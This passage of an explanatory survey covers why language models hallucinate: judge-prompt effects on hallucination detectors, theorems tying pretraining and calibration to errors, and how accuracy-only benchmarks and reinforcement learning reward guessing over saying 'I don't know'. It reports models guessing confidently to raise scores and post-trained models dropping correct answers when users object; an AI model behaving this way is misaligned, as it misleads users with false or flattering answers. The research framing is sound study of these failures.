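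GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of 300 Mistral-7B answers as hallucinated. It agreed with the annotator 52% of the time because about half of the 300 were hallucinated, but its kappa was 0.021.

### The same judges with a different prompt

The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. A second prompt asked for factual correctness and stated that correct details missing from the reference are not hallucinations. The table shows kappa with the first prompt and then with the second, for four of the seven judges:

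| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

GPT-5.4's low scores do not mean it is a poor judge, because it largely followed the faithfulness prompt and flagged anything the reference did not support, while the annotator was judging factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed between prompts, so someone who had tried only Claude could easily have missed the problem with the prompt. Claude seems to have left true elaborations unflagged even when the prompt ruled them out, so it may have matched the annotator by following the instructions less literally. Valjakka and colleagues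 did not establish why the two models differ.

The factual prompt did not help every judge. When given this prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinated answers, although it had passed a check on six simple cases.

The second prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each prompt and ran all four on GPT-5-mini. The faithfulness prompt reached a kappa of 0.409 in its short version and 0.305 in its structured version, while the factual correctness prompt reached 0.714 and 0.739. Switching from faithfulness to factual correctness therefore changed kappa far more than switching between the short and structured versions.

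Another experiment looked at the elaborations directly, using answers that both annotators had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cut each answer down to its core only by deleting words. For example, it kept "The River Yarra flows through the city of Melbourne" and deleted the remark that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. Human checkers rejected two of the 140 cuts. Across the other 138 pairs, the average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

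With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Both annotators had judged these answers correct, so by their standard all of the flags were false positives. Elaboration therefore caused many of the false positives, but it was not the only cause, since GPT-5-mini flagged 28 answers both before and after they were shortened.

These results affect how far published detector scores can be trusted. Several research groups have labelled answers by how closely their wording matches the reference, using ROUGE-L with various cut-offs. Valjakka and colleagues also tried a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another. At its standard setting, over 98% of its errors were false positives and its kappa was at most 0.053. A detector that accepts a true elaboration would score lower against labels like these.

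The study covers only English questions with short reference answers, and the three answering models were small. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. The judges disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The main comparison relies on one person's labels. Nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness, so the study can't show how well the judges would have agreed with people judging faithfulness.

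### Choosing a test for the task

A summary should usually be faithful to its source. A doctor who reads a summary of a consultation needs to know what is in the record, and a true fact from elsewhere could mislead the doctor if it appears to come from the patient. Maynez and colleagues, however, accepted unsupported additions if they are true and improve the summary. That may suit a sports report, but someone then has to check whether the additions are true.

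Answers to questions about a supplied document should be checked for both factual accuracy and faithfulness to the document. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) scores each answer twice, once against a correct answer and once by asking an AI judge whether the document supports it. Either score alone can mislead. An answer is accurate but unfaithful if the model gives it correctly from memory, as Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system sometimes seemed to do. An answer can also follow an outdated encyclopedia exactly and be wrong.

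For open questions with no supplied source, factual correctness is normally the right test. A short reference answer does not include everything true about the subject. Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark papers state which test they intend, and that researchers check automatic labels against a small set of human labels made with the same test.

A model can pass either test without being useful. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question gets a perfect faithfulness score, and attributes some of ChatGPT-5-mini's high scores on long documents to refusals. A model that refuses every question would also pass the factual-correctness test. A model can also pass the faithfulness test by copying the first sentence of an article. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how many questions a model answers, or how much of the important content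 it includes.

### When the source is wrong

A summary of a witness statement should keep the witness's mistakes, but if an engineer needs the length of the Harlan Bridge to buy cable, repeating a misprint from the source does harm. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) notes that supplied evidence may conflict with what a model learned in training. When it does, the model's memory may be right, or it may be older and less reliable than the evidence.

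Some tests deliberately reward models for keeping to a false source. *The Map of Misbelief* describes a part of the FaithEval benchmark that uses passages contradicting real-world knowledge to see whether models rely on the passage. This is a sensible test of faithfulness, but a model that does well on it is also likely to repeat a false figure from a source, such as "412 metres".

Attributing a claim to its source often avoids the conflict between faithfulness and accuracy. "The source gives the length as 412 metres" is both faithful and true, whatever the real length is. A model with access to other records could add that they give 421 metres. Under the faithfulness formula, that addition would count as a hallucination because the source does not support it, so the annotation instructions need an exception.

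Evaluators can also give each claim two labels, one for whether the source supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and one for whether it is true, false or unknown. This takes more work because they have to look for outside evidence on every claim. Deciding in advance which source takes precedence, as the unified definition requires, takes less work.

### Smaller units leave the choice open

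Splitting an answer into claims or marking individual words shows where an error is but, as Valjakka and colleagues point out, doesn't settle whether to test for faithfulness or factuality. In the bridge answer, an annotator checking faithfulness would mark "1937" and "carries about 9,000 cars a day", seven words in all. An annotator checking factuality, who knew the true length and traffic figure, would mark only "1937" and "412". Neither has made a mistake, and they agree on 17 of the 24 words, or 71%. But most words are fine under either test, so chance alone would produce 67% agreement, and their kappa is only about 0.11.

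## Why training on text produces false statements

The year "1937" in the bridge answer fails both tests. The model might have learned it from a web page with the wrong date, as happens with some hallucinations. But Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if every text in the training data is true. Their proof connects writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid, which looks like an easier task.

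### Writing and judging

Kalai and colleagues divide the texts that a model might plausibly produce into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*, where an error contains at least one falsehood. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in the two sets. Real text follows a probability distribution *p*, which they assume never produces an error, so *p*(*E*) = 0. The pretrained model's distribution, *p̂*, approximates *p*. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* assigns to the texts in *E*.

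The judging task is a test with one question, "Is this text valid?" Half of the test texts come from *p* and are therefore valid. The other half are random picks from *E*, each error being equally likely. A language model can take this test without any extra training, because a program can read the answers off its probabilities. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|*E*|, the program answers "valid", and otherwise it answers "error". The share of wrong answers is errᵢᵢᵥ, where the letters stand for "is it valid". Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

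err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. If *T* is the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|*E*|, then δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in real text.

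The proof treats the two kinds of wrong answer separately. If the program accepts a false text, the model must have given that text a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, while the test gives it a weight of 1/(2|*E*|). Each mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ.

If the program rejects a valid text, the model gives that text a probability at or below the cut-off. The total probability the model gives to all texts at or below the cut-off, valid or not, differs from their total probability in real text by at most δ. At most |*V*| of these texts are valid, and the model gives each at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts account for only a little of the model's total and errors make up the rest.

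In this sense, generating is at least as hard as classifying. To write only valid texts, a model must assign no probability to false ones, and a model that could do that while staying calibrated would also pass the test. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, said in a talk in December 2025, "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate." He immediately added that this can't be the full explanation, since a model could say "I don't know" every time. The theorem allows for such a model through δ.

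### Ten bridges

As an example, suppose real texts mention ten bridges equally often, and each bridge could have opened in any of 100 years. That makes 1,000 possible statements about opening years, 10 true and 990 false. "I don't know" is an eleventh valid text, although nobody in this example writes it. So |*V*|/|*E*| is 11/990, or about 1.1%, and the cut-off is 1/990, or about 0.101%.

The training data included the opening years of eight bridges. It mentioned the other two but gave no clue to their dates. The model could give each of the eight true statements a probability of 10% and spread the remaining 20% evenly over the 200 statements about the other two bridges. Each of those gets 0.1%, just under the cut-off, so the program accepts the eight known facts and rejects the other 200 statements, two of which are true. Those two make up 20% of real text and therefore 10% of the test,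 so errᵢᵢᵥ is 10%. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% − 1.1% = 18.9%. The actual rate is 19.8%, because 198 of the 200 statements are false and each has a probability of 0.1%.

The model could also avoid the two bridges altogether, or write "I don't know" in that 20% of cases:

| What the model does about the two unknown bridges | Error rate | δ | Lower bound from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
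| Guesses a year | 19.8% | 0 | 18.9% |
| Never mentions them | 0 | 20% | None |
| Writes "I don't know" | 0 | 20% | None |

The second and third models never produce false statements, but they are worse at predicting new text. One new text in five will give the opening year of an unknown bridge. The guessing model assigns that year a probability of 0.001, which gives an error of 6.91 on the usual measure, and its average error over all new text is 3.22. The other two models assign the year a probability of zero, which makes their error infinite. On the training data alone, the model that never mentions the unknown bridges would have a lower error than the guessing model, 2.08 against 2.30. But pretraining aims to predict text in general, and a model that only reproduces its training data does not do this.

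Kalai and colleagues also give a general reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Suppose one multiplied the probabilities of all the texts in *T* by the same factor, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. The size of δ equals the rate at which the average error changes as that factor moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, adjusting the factor would still improve the model's predictions, so training has not reached its best point.

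This is a weak form of calibration. A fully calibrated forecaster sees rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage, whereas δ uses only one probability cut-off. Even a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero. There is also some direct evidence of calibration from OpenAI, which found its GPT-4 base model well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning, although choosing among four letters is very different from writing free text.

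Kalai and colleagues show that adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training data isn't enough to solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they themselves lack a fact, and a calibrated model learns how often they do so. If the writers of 5% of real texts about a bridge's opening year say they don't know it, the model will output "I don't know" 5% of the time and guess in the other 95%, even when the year wasn't in its training data.

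### Facts that appear once

Nobody knows which facts are missing from a training collection of trillions of tokens, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how much is missing. Suppose ten training statements give the opening years of bridges. Four are about one bridge, three are about another, and three more bridges get one statement each. Because three of the ten statements are about bridges mentioned only once, the Good–Turing estimate is a 30% chance that the next statement will be about a bridge not yet mentioned.

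This is because, if we remove each statement in turn, the other nine still cover its bridge, except for the three bridges that appear only once. The chance of meeting something new is called the missing mass.

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. Each question *c* has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, and "I don't know" is also valid. *N* is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by *N*. |*E*꜀| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. With a probability of at least 99%:

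err ≥ sr − 2/min |*E*꜀| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90%, so the bound is useless. For the theorem's upper bound, they construct in their supplement a calibrated model that would get at most about 20.1% wrong with 100 million examples, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

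The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. In the ten statements above, three of the five bridges appear once, but the singleton rate is 30%, because it counts three statements out of ten. The facts seen once only indicate how many others are missing from the training data. The theorem doesn't imply that models get the facts seen once wrong. The model in the supplement memorizes every answer it has seen, even once, and makes all its mistakes on answers it has never seen.

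The central step of the proof is to imagine that someone chooses the missing answers after training has finished. The timing makes no difference because nothing in the training data depends on those answers, so the model can only guess them.

The idea goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved a similar bound without prompts or "I don't know" answers. One of its examples is the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that makes up whole sentences of this kind will rarely produce a true one. If half of all such sentences appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the ones it generates.

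### Capitals, spelling and book titles

Countries' capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. Theorem 3 therefore sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Spelling has patterns, so a model can learn to reject "Greatings" without having seen that misspelling, and errᵢᵢᵥ stays low. Birthdays follow no such patterns, and most are not repeated often. According to the OpenAI preprint of the same work, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

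Theorem 3 explains invented titles of books and articles less well. Publications usually appear in many places, such as CVs, catalogues and other people's references, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations of early chatbots. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum rate of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model's limited capacity may be the cause.

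Theorem 1 allows for errors caused by a poor model, because such a model also misjudges which statements are valid. The OpenAI preprint gives the example of trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and choose each word based on the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

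Counting letters is a more recent case. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Both models read text as tokens rather than individual letters, but R1's written reasoning separated the letters so that it could count them.

According to the preprint, models can also produce false statements when a question is unlike anything in their training data, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, or when no computer could solve the problem in a reasonable time, such as breaking strong encryption.

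### The assumptions

The theorems assume true training data, and Theorem 3 also assumes that prompts in use resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either assumption fails. But if the model is not calibrated, δ can be large enough that the minimum disappears, as in the last two rows of the bridge table.

The assumption that facts are random also matters, because real facts often provide evidence about other facts. If a model has learned when Ruth Okafor lived, it can rule out most years for the opening of the Harlan Bridge, even if it can't identify the right one.

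Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how far the predicted relationship holds in real but small models. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often facts repeated, they raised the share of facts seen only once from 0 to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed well below that share, which the theory permits because miscalibration also rose.

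They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, repeating some examples to make the models less well calibrated. In T5-Small, with 27.65% of facts appearing once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, whereas without the repetition it kept improving slowly. In the two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. The experiments support the link between rare facts, calibration and hallucination, but they are much weaker evidence that repeating examples would reduce hallucination in large models.

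Giving up calibration reliably prevents hallucination only if the model also gives up innovation, which Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model with any innovation will, with high probability, hallucinate, however much training data it has. The model in the bridge table that never mentions the unknown bridges avoids hallucinating because it only repeats statements it has seen.

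The result assumes that true statements are rare among possible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum that nobody has written down. The result therefore implies a high rate of false statements about arbitrary facts, but it has little bearing on new statements that a model can derive.

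### Errors about facts in the training data

In Theorem 3, a model errs because the answer was not in its training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider the opposite case, where the training data contains every fact and no errors, and any statement not in the data counts as false. The model only has to record which statements were in the data, but its memory is too small to do this exactly.

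Programmers have long used Bloom filters, compact data structures that recognize every item on a list but also accept a few that aren't on it. Guo and Li prove that when false statements vastly outnumber facts, a system that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1% of false statements takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting 0.1% takes about 10. Each tenfold reduction requires another 3.3 bits, and in this limit no finite amount of memory brings the rate to zero.

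Under the logarithmic error measure that developers use in training, a model with limited memory does best by being highly confident about every fact and equally confident about some false statements. Forgetting some facts, or being unsure about all of them, would result in a larger error. Setting a stricter threshold for answering does not separate the facts from these false statements, because both have the same scores, and the model would then refuse questions about facts it knows. Guo and Li found the same tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs.

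This account explains invented book titles better than Theorem 3 does, but it is harder to apply because nobody can directly determine how much of a large model's memory is available for book titles. Guo and Li argue that it may be far less than one would expect from the number of parameters, because grammar and reasoning help with more predictions and so take up capacity first. Their analysis also supports using retrieval, which lets the model look facts up instead of storing them. A real model can have both gaps in its data and a limited memory, although Guo and Li present their setting as fundamentally different from that of Kalai and colleagues.

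### False and mismatched training data

Real training data contains falsehoods. If a quarter of the web pages that date the Harlan Bridge gave 1937, a model that predicts web pages well would write 1937 about a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues, whose 2022 TruthfulQA benchmark covers common misconceptions, called such errors "imitative falsehoods". According to the OpenAI preprint, post-training has reduced them, along with conspiracy theories. Reducing them is presumably easier than fixing wrong birthdays, since trainers can look for popular misconceptions but can't list every date missing from a model's training data.

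None of this explains why a model would write "1937" when its source gives the correct year. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for models to hallucinate about a supplied source, because a system could check its answer against the source and discard the mistakes. However, their reasoning leaves out what models learn from training pairs in which the output doesn't match the source.

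Suppose a training example pairs the short source text about the Harlan Bridge with a description that mentions 9,000 cars a day, a figure the writer knew from elsewhere. A model trained on many such pairs will learn that good descriptions contain details missing from the source, and it will add some of its own. Ji and colleagues call this mismatch source-target divergence. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) treats this divergence, which often results from poor filtering of large datasets, as a primary cause of hallucination.

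The XSum results from Maynez and colleagues fit this explanation, since the four systems had learned from other pairs in the same collection and added unsupported content about as often as the journalists did. The similar rates don't prove the cause, which would take an experiment that trained the same system on matched and mismatched pairs. The effect should be strongest in systems trained for one task on one such collection, and weaker in a general chatbot.

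### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, give the proof that Cossio described, which counts any departure from the single correct output as a hallucination. Using diagonalization, they list all the models of a given kind, at every stage of their training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and all possible questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to *s*₀ as something other than what *h*₀ answers, the correct answer to *s*₁ as something other than what *h*₁ answers, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, whatever its design or training data. In a variant of the argument, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

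The weak point of the proof is that Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers to contradict the models. For any model, there is some possible set of truths that it gets wrong, but real facts, such as the opening dates of bridges, weren't chosen that way. The paper also includes some concrete tasks, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 50 there are more than 10¹⁵ strings, so no practical model could finish, though a model could still respond that the task is too long.

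A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions yet very rarely give a wrong answer, if people hardly ever ask those questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply in its title.

The OpenAI preprint gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be calibrated in the sense of Theorem 1.

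The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to systems that draw on outside knowledge. They claim that a model that answers any question beyond its training data will be wrong "in some formal world". For the calculator, that would be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. The preprint's claim is about the actual world, where the calculator is right. Likewise, Kalai and colleagues' theorems apply to calibrated models, and Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

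However, a model that avoids falsehoods by declining to answer may not be very useful. Liu and colleagues object that better calibration and more abstention can suppress wrong outputs without correcting the model's faulty picture of the world, so the task still fails. If a user asks when the Harlan Bridge opened, "I don't know" is better than "1937", but the user still has to find the year. Guo and Li's result also implies that a model with limited memory will sometimes have to decline questions whose answers were in its training data. How often a model should decline depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and most benchmarks give no credit for declining.

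## How later training and scoring reward guessing

Suppose a test includes the question "When did the Harlan Bridge open?" without the source text. The answer "1931" earns one point, and any other reply, including "I don't know", earns zero. A model that gives 1931 a 60% probability can expect 0.6 points if it answers and zero if it declines. Even a model with no information about the date does better by naming a year, because a lucky guess earns a point and a wrong one scores the same as declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has a higher expected score than declining on every test scored this way. Some reply must be correct, so whatever probabilities the model assigns, at least one guess has a chance of earning the point.

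OpenAI uses birthdays as an example. Over 3,650 birthdays, a model that guesses at random would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. On accuracy alone, it would score higher than a model that declined to answer every time.

Two OpenAI models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues first gave them only the questions, then added that only correct answers would count and that the model should make its best guess:

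| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but is wrong more than three times as often. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. Its extra guesses add about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so declining was mostly the sensible choice.

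### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual remedy, long familiar from school exams, is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering has an expected score of

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*

This is above zero only when *q* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. For the model that is 60% sure of 1931, answering scores an average of 0.2 points under a penalty of 1 but −0.6 under a penalty of 3, so it should decline in the second case.

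Giving partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and declining 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They therefore propose stating the penalty in the prompt, an approach they call an open rubric. A model could then guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors could do serious harm. To do this, the model must be able to judge its own chance of being right, which is a separate skill.

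### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks behind four influential leaderboards. The benchmarks included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, programming tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Only WildBench, which uses real user requests, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its ten-point scale assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

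Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. But this measure does not by itself discourage guessing, since a model that answered every question wrongly while stating 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made much the same complaint about scoring when it launched its own benchmark, though it said that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as coding. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the benchmark, argues that rewarding guesses reinforces overconfidence during post-training. The benchmark tests factual recall and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini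 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the benchmark was one of nine tests in the firm's main ranking by October 2026, so at least one prominent leaderboard has changed since the survey.

### A consistency check under different scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring could discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four frontier models of the time. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer.

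The table shows the average score without the check and then with it. "Unstated" means that the model saw only the question, and "stated" means that the prompt explained the scoring:

| Model | Unstated, *L* = 0 | Unstated, *L* = 1 | Stated, *L* = 0 | Stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
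| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions and right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy measures only the share of questions answered correctly, so it fell 7 points despite the 30-point drop in wrong answers. A check that only withholds answers can never raise accuracy, however good it is at catching mistakes.

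With a penalty of 1, avoiding errors improves the score, and all four models score higher with the check than without it. This holds even when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so in that comparison applying the penalty matters more than stating it. Stating it also helps by changing how the models behave. Without any check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated the penalty.

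The small gains in the third column are weaker evidence. With no penalty, the prompt told the models never to decline, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Those gains show that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but they don't measure the effect of declining.

The experiment also used stated thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9. The check still helped at these thresholds. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but they overestimated how often they were right. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both thresholds, so each would have done better by declining every question.

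This experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It involved no model training, so it does not show how much such scores have shaped the models people use. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data, training methods and model versions partly by evaluation scores. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1931".

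### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also add errors more directly. If a model has never learned when the Harlan Bridge opened, fine-tuning it on the confident answer "1931" may teach it both that date and a habit of stating opening years it doesn't know.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-M. They asked the model each question many times to see which facts it already knew, then fine-tuned it on sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on questions about other facts fell roughly linearly with the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this decline.

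Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the answers in unfamiliar fine-tuning examples affect how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. If those examples answer "I don't know", the model tends to give that answer too. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, trained models on invented biographies and found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the models' recall of facts about the old ones.

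These controlled experiments tested question answering with models that are now old or small. They support teaching new facts through pretraining or retrieval and keeping fine-tuning examples close to what the model already knows. They can't show how many of a current chatbot's errors come from fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning and abstention

Reinforcement learning uses a scoring rule to train the model. In one common method, the model attempts each question several times. Training then makes a reply more likely if it scored above the average for that question and less likely if it scored below.

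Suppose ten attempts at the bridge question produce one "1931", eight wrong years and one "I don't know". If the correct answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, the average is 0.1. Training strengthens "1931", which is above average, and weakens "I don't know" as much as each wrong year. If a wrong year scores −1 instead, the average falls to −0.7. "I don't know" still scores zero, which is now above average, so training strengthens it.

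*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested for this effect with mathematics problems that lacked information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones restored much of the models' tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, which reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

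Reasoning models have had a similar problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with missing details or false premises. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, where one might expect it to help most. Some of that fine-tuning used worked examples rather than rewards, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. All three studies suggest that the cause is what developers reward and demonstrate, which they can change.

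Post-training can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from pretraining to release. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every post-trained version did to some extent. But base models already deferred to false claims in the prompt, so post-training does not cause all such errors.

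### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Models now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula does not include correct answers. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

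A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. If a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4, its rate is 60%, but only 6 of its 96 answers are wrong. The published accuracy and net scores allow the same comparison for real models, with some figures worked out from the others:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
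|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to guess on. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable, so its accuracy was between about 65% and 79%, and it gave wrong answers to between about 12% and 21% of all questions. The questions are hard, so these figures don't estimate how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

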